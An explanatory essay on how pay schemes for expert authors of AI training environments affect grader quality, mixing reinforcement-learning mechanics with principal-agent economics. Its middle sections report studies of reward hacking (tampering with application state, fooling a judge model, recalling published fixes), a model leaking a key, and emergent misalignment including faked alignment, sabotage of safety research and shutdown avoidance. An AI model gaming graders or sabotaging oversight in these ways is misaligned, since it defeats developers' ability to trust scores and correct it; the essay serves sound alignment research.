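# How paying experts for training environments shapes the quality of alignment data

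## Training environments, their authors and the ways authors are paid

A training environment is a simulated workplace in which a language model practices a job. It may contain a copied website, an inbox, a folder of contracts or a software project. AI developers use environments for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers can write much of the workplace, its tasks and the scoring programs themselves when the subject is programming or mathematics. They mostly can't do this for corporate law or medicine, so developers pay lawyers and doctors to do it.

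Training environments are hard to judge when they are sold. A buyer can quickly see whether the copied website loads, but may not find out until much later, if ever, that the scoring program rewards the wrong thing. An hourly wage, a prize and a royalty therefore give the same lawyer different reasons to go back and fix a loophole that nobody else has noticed.

### From an expense claim to a change in the model

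Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI. They list filing an expense report among the office tasks for which demand is growing. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test for models that operate software, includes a mock version of Concur, a commercial expense program. The most fully documented expense task is in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks that XLANG Lab and its collaborators built. In this task, a traveler who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford wants the registration, flights and hotel reimbursed.

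Suppose a bookkeeper who has approved travel claims for years writes this task for a developer. The annotators who built the real task worked inside the project and made it for testing, but the parts are the same. The bookkeeper knows where claims go wrong, such as when people copy the wrong line from a receipt. One receipt in the real task lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99.

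Her idea needs an environment, the setting in which the model acts, with the tools and information it can use. In this case, the environment is a desktop with a copied reimbursement program, an inbox, a bank's website and the employer's travel policy. The employee number appears only in an older report, so the model has to think to look there. *OSWorld 2.0* uses copies because live sites change their layout and block automated visitors. Copies also make it easy to start every attempt from the same clean state. NVIDIA's *Environments* explains that this lets a developer attribute the score to what the model did.

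Each task the bookkeeper writes for the environment consists of one instruction to the model and a grader, which is the program, rubric or judging model that scores an attempt. The instruction is worded much like a request from a colleague, such as "submit my claim", "follow the guideline" or "take my details from last time". In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), the grader is a short program that inspects the final state of the site and returns pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* instead gives partial credit, with about 27 checkpoints per task. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026) found in *The ultimate guide to RL environments* that the name for a grader varies across software frameworks.

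The model then attempts the task, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. In a rollout of the expense task that the benchmark's builders published, the model took 493 steps across five applications. It read the policy, matched receipts to bank charges, wrote a script to assemble the attachments and submitted the claim. The grader gave it 0.76 out of 1 because the model got a detail of the daily allowance wrong and left out some images.

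Training takes many rollouts of the same task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own model, describes 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 tasks at every training step, about 25,000 in all. The share of rollouts on a task that the grader scores as successful is the pass rate. A common training method called GRPO, which Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for environments, uses in its training software, compares each rollout with the others on the same task:

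$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of one rollout, $\bar{r}$ the average score of its group and $s$ the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 expense claims pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The software then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the steps in the positive rollouts more likely and those in the negative ones less likely. This moves the model's behavior slightly toward the bookkeeper's opinion of a proper expense claim.

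### When every attempt gets the same score

The method learns from differences between scores. If all 16 claims fail, or all 16 pass, every score equals the average, every $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the computation that produced the rollouts.

Tasks that a model almost always passes or almost always fails also waste a lot of work. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ rollouts all agree, making the group empty, as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a task with pass rate $p$. With 16 rollouts, a task with a 25% pass rate produces an empty group about 1% of the time, and a task with a 2% pass rate does so 72% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured* (2026) tracked 901 prompts through five training runs with eight rollouts each and found a similar pattern. The filter discarded 68% of the appearances of prompts classed as unlearnable,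 compared with 21% for easy prompts.

Partial credit is one exception, since two failed claims that score 0.4 and 0.76 still differ. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes newer methods that extract some signal even from groups with identical scores, for example from how uncertain the model was at each word. A task with a 100% pass rate is also still useful as a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running such tasks continuously to catch a model getting worse at something it could do before.

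A pass rate of zero can also mean that the task is broken. Anthropic warns that this is usually the case when a strong model fails all of a hundred attempts. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The difficulty of the bookkeeper's work depends on which model attempts it, so an ideal task can become useless within months even if its wording stays the same.

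### Why a capability task is also alignment data

Prime Intellect describes training environments and agent evaluations as "basically the same thing": a set of tasks, a way for the model to interact with them, and scoring rules. NVIDIA likewise notes that a grader's score serves as a benchmark result in testing and as the reward in training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model that was trained and tested on environments from the same software library. An author may not know whether her work will be used for training or testing, and even the company selling it may not know. One founder told Barber and Denain that the question would be "pretty hard to answer".

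Alignment data means environments, evaluations and human judgments that teach a model to behave as its developers intend, or test whether it does. The term covers tasks about honesty or dangerous requests, but also tasks that might be classed as capabilities work, such as filing an expense claim. When a receipt is missing, a model can ask the traveler or invent a plausible amount, and the grader determines which behavior training strengthens.

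A programming task in *OSWorld 2.0* shows how easily a grader can reward unsafe behavior. The model had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code, and the builders had planted fake passwords and keys among the files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed credentials, called them "not relevant", and uploaded the project with a key still in it. The main grader gave full marks. A separate safety check caught the leak, but a developer who trained on the main score alone would have rewarded the leak.

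### What makes a task good, and what a buyer can see of it

The people who buy environments care most about having a sound grader. "High reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked", one of them told Barber and Denain. Reward hacking is getting a high score from the grader without doing what the author wanted. If the bookkeeper's grader only looks for a claim marked "submitted" in the program's database, a model can write that word into the database and never open a receipt. In 6 of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 did modify an application's internal state directly. Graders can also reject good work. Anthropic mentions tasks from the evaluator METR in which the instructions were to reach a stated threshold but the grader required models to exceed it, so models lost points for following the instructions.

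The instruction has to be fair and solvable. Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict on an attempt, and that a reference solution passes the grader. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) gives its reviewers a more mechanical checklist, under which the grader should test for everything the instruction requires and nothing else.

Useful difficulty means that the model in training solves the task on some attempts and fails on others. Realism means that the files, software and habits resemble those of actual work. Environments often lack it. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain about "useless bad environments" built on buggy copies of websites. Novelty means that the task isn't a near-duplicate of one the buyer already owns and that the model can't find the answer ready-made. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that models repairing old software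 bugs downloaded a newer release of the same program and copied the published fix.

A buyer can check part of this on delivery and has to take the rest on trust:

| Quality | Checkable on delivery | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sound grader | The reference solution passes; known wrong attempts fail | Resistance to shortcuts that nobody has tried yet |
| Fair, solvable instruction | A second expert solves the task without help | Valid but unusual solutions that the grader rejects |
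| Useful difficulty | Pass rate on current models | How soon later models outgrow the task |
| Realism | The software runs; names, dates and amounts agree | Whether people in the profession really work this way |
| Novelty | Overlap with public tasks and the buyer's own stock | Reuse of work that the author sold privately elsewhere |

Hidden quality is the part of a work's quality that the buyer cannot check when paying. *Screen2Bench* (2026) contains an example in a task that an AI system wrote. The model must fax documents to a medical supplier and then record the fax in a signed note on the patient's chart. The program that checks the result does not check the note, a flaw that watching correct attempts would not reveal. It accepted 8 of 23 simulated wrong attempts.

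Whether a flaw in an environment stays hidden depends partly on how much the buyer will spend on looking for it. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi ran a "hack agent" against its coding environments, and that the agent found many exploits the company's own cleanup had missed, then more after each round of repairs. Xiaomi continued until the agent found none. It still audited rollouts during training, because an improving model may find shortcuts that the agent missed.

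### Authors, vendors and buyers

An author is an expert who writes training environments. The buyer is usually a laboratory, meaning a company that trains AI models. Often a vendor recruits and pays the experts, reviews their work and sells it to the buyer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the authors include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

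When a laboratory buys training environments through a vendor, the terms on which it pays the vendor can differ from those on which the vendor pays the author. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that his company pays experts by the hour but sells mostly by the task. It also builds collections at its own expense and sells them to several customers. When Mercor sells by the task, a rejected task costs it money, but the author is still paid for her hours, though she may not get another project. Some laboratories employ their own authors instead of using a vendor.

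Authors can be far removed from the buyers of their work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a former journalist who joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, model answers and criteria for judging them. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". On the buying side, a laboratory researcher who spoke to Barber and Denain worried about contractors' motivation, and asked how anyone can be sure that they aren't just having a language model do the job.

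### Forms of payment

The bookkeeper could earn her money in any of the following ways. The sums are invented.

An hourly wage pays for time, whatever that time produces. At $50 an hour, an author earns $400 for eight hours on the expense task and $100 more for two hours spent trying to break her own grader. A flat fee is a fixed sum for an accepted piece of work, whatever happens to it later. If the fee is $400, she earns the same for four hours as for twenty, and she isn't paid for the two extra hours on the grader unless acceptance depends on them.

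A bounty is a flat fee, announced in advance, for anyone who delivers work that passes review. A company might offer $400 for a working training environment for handling expenses. A bookkeeper could submit one without a contract, but she wouldn't be paid if it failed review. In a prize competition, the organizer ranks the entries and pays only for the best one. If 100 people compete for a single $5,000 prize, the average payment is $50 per entrant, but 99 of them receive nothing.

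A bonus is extra pay for work that meets a stated condition. An author might receive $400 in base pay and another $100 if two reviewers fail to trick the grader. The condition largely determines what the bonus encourages. A bonus for finishing ten tasks a week would push her to work quickly rather than make the grader hard to trick.

A royalty gives an author a share of the later revenue from her work. At 5%, licenses worth $20,000 bring her $1,000, and an environment that no one licenses brings her nothing. Usage-based payment grows with how often buyers use the work, whether or not that use earns revenue. At one cent per rollout, a laboratory that runs her task 16 times at each of 1,000 training steps owes her $160. To claim it, she would need the rollout count, which only the laboratory has.

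## How a flaw in an environment reaches the model

A careless author can make three mistakes that change what a model learns from her task. Her grader can accept cheating, reject correct work, or check for something other than what her instruction specifies. The training software uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish a task with any of these flaws from a sound one.

### A grader that accepts cheating

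Suppose a model can pass an expense-claim task by writing "submitted" into the database instead of filing the claim. In a group of 16 rollouts, 2 use this trick and pass, while 14 try to file the claim properly and 4 of them succeed. The GRPO formula gives each of the six passing rollouts an advantage of +1.29 and each of the ten failures −0.77. The trick therefore averages +1.29 and the honest attempts average −0.18, so the next group will probably use the trick more often.

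*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, reports a similar problem when the benchmark's grader was used in training. On search tasks, the model learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the work, causing it to pass failed attempts. The trick stopped working after the builders added a style check.

### A grader that rejects correct work

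If some of the failed rollouts were correct claims with the receipts in an unexpected order, training discourages them as much as it discourages claims with invented amounts. Wrong answers in an answer key have the same effect, and even Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, contains some.

A grader can also reject most correct work but pass a model that remembers the published fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples from a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. One task asks for type information to appear in a program's diagrams. Its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions don't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. The tests of a second task need an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning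 shows that it remembered this setting from a later release of the software. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Remembering published fixes inflates a model's test score, and training on such tasks would reward the model for it.

### An instruction that contradicts its grader

Now suppose the instruction tells the model to follow a travel policy that limits hotels to $300 a night, but the grader requires a claim for the full $461.50 on the receipt. Fifteen rollouts stay within the limit and fail. One ignores it, passes, and gets +3.87, more than twice what each success gets when four claims pass. The formula divides by the standard deviation, which is small when successes are rare, so a lone success has a large effect. In this case, it makes the model more likely to disregard an instruction.

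Accidental mismatches are usually milder. OpenAI describes a task from a mathematics library in which the instruction describes one bug but the tests cover three, so models often fix only the described bug and fail. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found 15 training examples in which the model's solution followed the instruction more closely than the reference solution did. A language model had written those instructions.

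Researchers who study cheating deliberately create contradictions between tasks and their tests. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, changed the tests of 103 programming problems to demand wrong results. They described some ways to cheat in the prompt and trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on the problems. By the end, the runs that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on exploitable coding environments and then gave it new tasks with tests that contradicted the instruction. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. They had also taught some copies of the model a list of principles, including never to game an evaluation, but those copies learned to cheat too.

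### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that cheating spread beyond coding tasks, which makes it a broader problem.

Researchers started from a model that had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They taught it about several cheats, through either invented documents or hints in the prompt. One cheat ends the test program early with a signal that means success. They then trained the model on programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own Claude models and knew to be exploitable.

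The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it got worse on tests of quite different misconduct. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in roughly half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they gave it a coding job from their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Nobody had trained it to do either. This pattern, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many others, is called emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny suspect that models learn during pretraining to associate cheating with bad character.

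MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using a wider range of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last of these, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated almost all the time. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat isn't learning to break rules. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts was less successful, because the model behaved well in chats but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. An environment author can supply only the first remedy, by writing a grader that resists cheating.

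Taylor, Chua and colleagues had found a similar spread earlier in 2025 with much tamer material. Their *School of Reward Hacks* consists of about a thousand short, harmless tasks with answers that exploit the grading. In a task that Khursheed and colleagues describe, the model has to write a thank-you note and is told that the grader counts phrases like "grateful". After training on the collection, GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. Some other models learned to cheat without much wider misconduct. These tasks are closer to office work than Anthropic's. However, the researchers gave the models cheating answers to imitate, whereas a model in an expense environment would have to discover the cheat.

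Researchers outside Anthropic have found the cheating easier to reproduce than the misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt contained hints. But the worst of these runs averaged only 4% to 6.4% on the misconduct tests, and the largest model hardly changed. Among models that had learned about the cheats from documents, the average reached 12.8%, mostly because of one scenario in which the model can frame a colleague for a violation.

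Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama. Their cheating models were more misaligned than models trained on a repaired version of the same environment, and inoculation prompting removed nearly all of the difference. Golechha and colleagues saw no benefit from inoculation, but their experiment could hardly have detected one because there was so little misconduct to begin with and the error bars were so wide.

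Remedies for flawed training data can also hide the misalignment it causes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a format that resembled code. Inoculation prompting, another remedy, left similar triggers, though fewer when the model trained on its own answers. These experiments used imitation, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Still, a laboratory that buys thousands of environments will probably have a few bad tasks among many good ones, and a standard safety test could miss any misalignment the bad ones cause.

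Apart from *School of Reward Hacks*, nearly all of this evidence comes from programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small testbed for studying how cheating arises in training, calls it an open question whether the cheating spreads beyond code. It is therefore uncertain whether a loophole in the bookkeeper's task would do comparable damage. A task author who wanted to do damage might get past the buyer's checks, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

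### How common flawed graders are

The best-known audit concerns SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 tasks with the `get_annotation` problem. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI had kept only those that seemed sound. For the audit, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the instruction.

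Hard tasks are more likely to be broken, so the rate for the whole set must be lower. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the set would be flawed. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. It withdrew the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

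To find graders that accept cheating, an auditor has to cheat. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Rajan had models write wrong solutions to programming tasks and counted one as a success only if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution.

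| Audit | Sample | Flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 hard tasks | Faulty tests or instruction | 59.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues, five command-line benchmarks | 1,860 tasks | Grader accepts cheating | 22% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 tasks | Grader accepts cheating | 53% |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified, older attacker | 49 tasks | Tests accept a deviating solution | 22.4% |
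| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified, newer attacker | 49 tasks | Tests accept a deviating solution | 57.8% |
| Rajan, Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 tasks | Grader accepts cheating | 3.2% |
| Rajan, training data of a coding agent | 873 passing attempts | Tests rewarded a wrong fix | 6.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same 49 tasks. Both could see part of the reference solution, which a model in training could not see. Without that help, the newer model's success rate fell to 32%, still higher than the older model's. A grader that resists today's models may therefore fail against next year's, even if nobody changes it.

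The 6.9% figure is the closest to actual training because it comes from attempts that developers used to train an open coding agent. They had kept these attempts because each one passed its tests. One of the wrong fixes left a login service without its check for an encrypted connection. Language models judged which fixes were wrong, and the rate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which reviews are counted.

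Experts may object to solutions that pass the tests. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review solutions that the benchmark's grader had passed, and the maintainers would have refused to merge many of them. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

All these audits cover public collections, and most of the tasks come from software projects. No comparable figures exist for environments that laboratories buy privately from accountants or lawyers.

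### Harmless flaws and repairs

Many flaws do no damage. Of the 873 training attempts, 169 differed from the reference solution on a case that the instruction described, but the reviewing models classed 91 of these as harmless, such as a different order or format. Rajan also cites a preregistered experiment by Zhang (2026) in which leaky tests changed scores on new problems after training by only 0.20 points. This result is reassuring about skill at simple Python problems, but it doesn't address the kind of misconduct that Anthropic found.

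A loophole also has no effect on training unless some rollout uses it. Models seem to use loopholes rarely when they aren't searching for them. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, Rajan set aside tasks with known problems and confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 that had passed. A loophole can do more harm in training than in a single test, because the first rollout that uses it makes later rollouts more likely to use it too.

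Laboratories can repair tasks before training on them, as Xiaomi did with its coding environments. Zeng and colleagues automated this with one model that looks for cheats and another that fixes the grader. They repeated the cycle until the first model failed to find a cheat or the budget ran out. On 102 tasks, Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its honest success rate barely changed. When Opus 5 could read the grader's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts.

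Repairs can also replace one flaw with another. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known cheats, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution. The pipeline discarded these tests automatically, but it could do so only because someone had supplied a correct solution to check them against.

A laboratory can also drop a doubtful task, which matters little if it has plenty of others. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tested 100 tasks from the new version and found that 23 could still be passed by cheating.

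## What pay rewards when part of the work cannot be checked

A laboratory that pays a bookkeeper for an expense environment wants a careful grader, but it can't see how much thought she puts into it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: the principal pays the agent for work that depends on effort the principal can't observe. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient as examples. A vendor of environments is both agent and principal, since it works for the laboratory and hires the author.

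In the simplest version, the agent has one task, and the result is her effort plus luck. Paying her for results makes her work harder, but it also makes her income depend on luck, and a cautious person wants compensation for that. The best contract therefore gives her only a share of what she produces, and a smaller share when the measurement is noisier.

This theory did not explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they could easily measure output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained it with a model in which the agent has more than one task.

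### A bonus for visible work

Suppose the bookkeeper divides her effort between visible work $v$, such as copying the reimbursement website, and hidden work $h$, such as looking for ways to cheat her own grader. The job has a personal cost to her, in arbitrary units, of

$$C = \frac{(v+h-10)^2}{2}$$

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to some limit. The expert's limit is ten units of effort. Working that much is no burden to her, but each unit beyond it burdens her more than the last.

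Under a flat fee, she works ten units, because an eleventh would be a burden to her and earn her nothing. She doesn't care how she divides them, so she will split them five and five if the buyer asks. If the environment is worth $v$ times $h$ to the buyer, that split makes it worth 25.

Now the buyer adds a bonus of 4 for each unit of visible work. The expert keeps working until the bonus only just makes up for the effort of one more unit, which happens when $v+h-10=4$, or at 14 units. Hidden work is just as tiring as visible work and earns nothing, so all 14 units are visible. She does 40% more work than before, but the buyer gets a polished copy of an expense program with a worthless grader, so the environment is worth 14 times 0, or nothing.

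Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasurable part of a job is essential and the agent can shift effort freely, the best contract in their model contains no bonus, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why homeowners rarely write penalties for delay into remodeling contracts. A builder facing such a penalty would save time by giving less attention to courtesy and detail, which the homeowner can't measure. Penalties for delay are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

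The value falls to zero because the example multiplies $v$ by $h$. If the environment were worth $v+h$, the bonus would raise its value from 10 to 14. Multiplication seems closer to the truth for training environments, since a realistic website doesn't make up for a grader that teaches the model to cheat. The example also assumes that time spent on the website does nothing to improve the grader. If building the website helped the bookkeeper notice loopholes, a bonus for the website would do less harm and might even help.

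This is harder to apply to flat fees because an author, unlike the bookkeeper in the example, who has one job, can often start another task as soon as a buyer accepts the last. At $400 per accepted task, she makes $50 an hour if she spends eight hours on each and writes a careful grader, and $100 an hour if she spends four hours without writing one. A series of flat fees therefore works much like a bonus for visible work. An hourly wage or a salary is closer to the fixed pay in Holmstrom and Milgrom's result.

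### Adding an audit

The buyer could also pay for hidden work by checking some of it. Suppose an auditor examines the environment with probability $p$, and the buyer then pays 8 for each unit of hidden work the auditor finds. A unit of hidden work earns $8p$ on average, while a unit of visible work still earns 4. If $p$ is below one half, hidden work earns less than visible work, so the expert does none of it and the audit has no effect on the grader.

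| Pay | Visible work | Hidden work | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee only | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Bonus of 4 for visible work | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Same bonus, 40% chance of audit | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Same bonus, 50% chance of audit | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Same bonus, 60% chance of audit | 0 | 14.8 | 0 |

At 50%, both kinds of work pay the same, so the bookkeeper is again indifferent between them and will split her effort as the buyer asks. This follows the equal compensation principle, under which an agent who divides her time between two activities must earn the same for an extra hour on either if the principal wants both. The extra effort costs her 8 and adds 24 to the environment's value, so both sides can gain once the buyer lowers the fixed fee to offset the bonuses.

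However, a small change in the probability can upset this balance. At 60%, the author neglects the website and perfects a grader for a workplace that doesn't exist. Real authors would shift their effort less abruptly, but in the same direction, and a buyer can't calculate the right probability without knowing how authors weigh their options. An author who dislikes risk, for example, values an even chance of 8 at less than a certain 4.

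The buyer can make the scheme more robust by requiring visible work for acceptance instead of paying a bonus for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a principal can set a perfectly measurable activity at any level. If the buyer rejects environments with fewer than seven units of visible work, and a unit of hidden work earns 3, 4 or 5 on average, the author does seven units of visible work and six, seven or eight units of hidden work, respectively. If the buyer then makes a mistake in setting the audit, it loses a little quality rather than all of it.

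A buyer can keep the visible bonus but make it smaller. Holmström calls this the indirect way to encourage quality, since an author who is paid less for quantity gives up less pay by working on quality. With a visible bonus of 1 instead of 4, an audit probability of one in eight is enough to balance quantity and quality. The author works only 11 units but splits them evenly, so the environment is worth about 30, still more than under the flat fee.

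All of this assumes that the auditor can see hidden work, but an attack on a grader tests only some of the possible cheats. The attack reveals that part of the grader's quality, so a bonus for surviving it gives the author a reason to neglect the cheats that the auditor doesn't try.

### Do people really neglect what they aren't paid for?

In the most direct test, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. A plausible reason is that workers on piece rates already had an incentive to hurry, so the bonus changed their behavior less. If so, a volume bonus would reduce quality more among environment authors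 paid by the hour than among those paid per task.

The experiment was fairly small. A working-paper version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* mentions 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations. In a 2015 draft, Hong and colleagues noted that most earlier studies had not found such a trade-off.

Expert work is harder to study, but *People, Practices, and Productivity*, a recent review (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025), includes some evidence from professionals. It covers a study of an international law firm where pay tied to output favored billable hours over mentoring, and another of a New Jersey scheme that gave doctors bonuses for reducing the cost of treating patients. Doctors who could admit patients to several hospitals sent healthier patients to the hospitals in the scheme, so costs appeared to fall even though comparable patients received the same care as before. An author who works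 for several vendors could similarly send each environment to the vendor whose bonus it is most likely to earn.

Agents may also produce the measured result without doing any of the intended work. Holmström cites Wells Fargo, an American bank that pushed its branches to sell more products to each customer. Some managers opened accounts that customers didn't know about. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and its reputation suffered. A weak grader is harder to recognize than a fake account, so a buyer of environments might take longer to notice the problem.

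Employers seem to have reached some of these conclusions themselves. Helper, Kleiner and Wang report that piece rates have been declining in manufacturing for decades, even though economists often recommend pay for performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who do use piece rates often also monitor quality carefully.

### What a royalty is worth to its author

A royalty postpones part of the pay until buyers know more about the environment. If they discover that models can cheat its grader, they stop licensing it and the author earns less. This fits a rule in Holmström's lecture that pay should depend on late information if it reveals something about the agent's effort. Lazear and Shaw (2007) give the example in *Personnel Economics* of a bank that pays its staff per loan. Borrowers may not default until years later, so the bank might do better to pay a salary.

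Waiting for that information makes the author's income risky. Holmstrom and Milgrom value an uncertain payment at its mean minus a charge for risk:

$$\text{worth to the author} = \text{mean} - \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the payment and ρ measures how much the author dislikes risk. If a royalty has a mean and standard deviation of $1,000 and the author's ρ is 0.001, the charge is 0.001 × 1,000,000 / 2, or $500, so the royalty is worth only $500 to her. She would prefer $600 in advance, and paying it would save the buyer $400 on average. If the royalty arrives after two years and she discounts later income by 10% a year, its value to her falls to about $413.

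The formula is exact only when possible incomes follow a bell curve and the author's dislike of risk doesn't change with her wealth. Royalties are usually more lopsided than a bell curve, so $500 is a rough figure.

Owning many environments reduces the risk. Suppose an author has ten environments whose royalties vary independently, each with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The total mean royalty is still $1,000, but the charge for risk falls to $50. A vendor with a large catalog can therefore bear this risk more cheaply than an author with one environment. The advantage shrinks if a single new AI model makes the whole catalog too easy.

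A royalty can also be a weak incentive. At 5%, an author who spends two hours improving a grader earns $50 an hour only if the work brings in $2,000 of additional licenses. She loses nothing from a loophole that no buyer finds.

Royalties reward durability better. An author who expects income from next year's licenses has a reason to repair the website and strengthen the grader as models find new ways to exploit it. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a similar case in fast-food restaurants. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. The company can safely give an owner a strong incentive to sell because she bears the loss if the restaurant is neglected, whereas a manager with the same incentive might let it run down.

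In this theory, ownership suits agents who tolerate risk and assets whose value is fairly predictable. The value of a training environment is often hard to predict, because the environment becomes less useful as models improve.

### Pay also changes who does the work

An author may know things about her environment that the buyer doesn't, and her choice of pay can reveal them. Suppose the buyer offers either $600 now or the royalty. An author who expects $1,000 from the royalty takes the $600 because the royalty is risky. An author who has spent days attacking her own grader might expect $1,500 with the same standard deviation. The royalty is then worth $1,000 to her even after allowing for the risk, so she takes it. Her choice gives the buyer evidence about the environment that an inspection might have missed.

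This is self-selection, which Lazear and Shaw explain by comparing an employer that measures each worker's output with one that pays everybody the average. The best workers leave the second employer for the first. The sorting is imperfect, though, because people misjudge themselves. Hoffman and Stanton describe a laboratory experiment in which overconfident people were more likely to choose pay that rose steeply with performance. A royalty would likewise attract some authors who overrate their graders, along with authors whose graders are good.

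The best-known evidence comes from Safelite, which replaces car windshields. In 1994 and 1995, it moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging $20 per windshield, and guaranteed them about $11 an hour if they would have earned less. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose.

Some of that gain came from people working harder and some from a change in who worked there. In an earlier draft, Lazear (1996) separated the two by comparing each installer's output before and after the switch. He reported gains of 36% overall and 20% for a given installer. These are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of output, equivalent to increases of about 43% and 22%. So roughly half of the gain came from extra effort, which is also Lazear and Shaw's estimate. Most of the rest probably came from sorting,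 as the company got better at keeping its fastest installers. Hoffman and Stanton call the gain "largely driven by sorting", which seems too strong given these figures.

Safelite had an advantage that environment buyers lack, because a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon and the company knows who installed it. The installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass before he could take another paid job, so the piece rate also rewarded quality. The study is good evidence that pay affects both effort and who applies, but it doesn't show what happens when faults stay hidden for a year.

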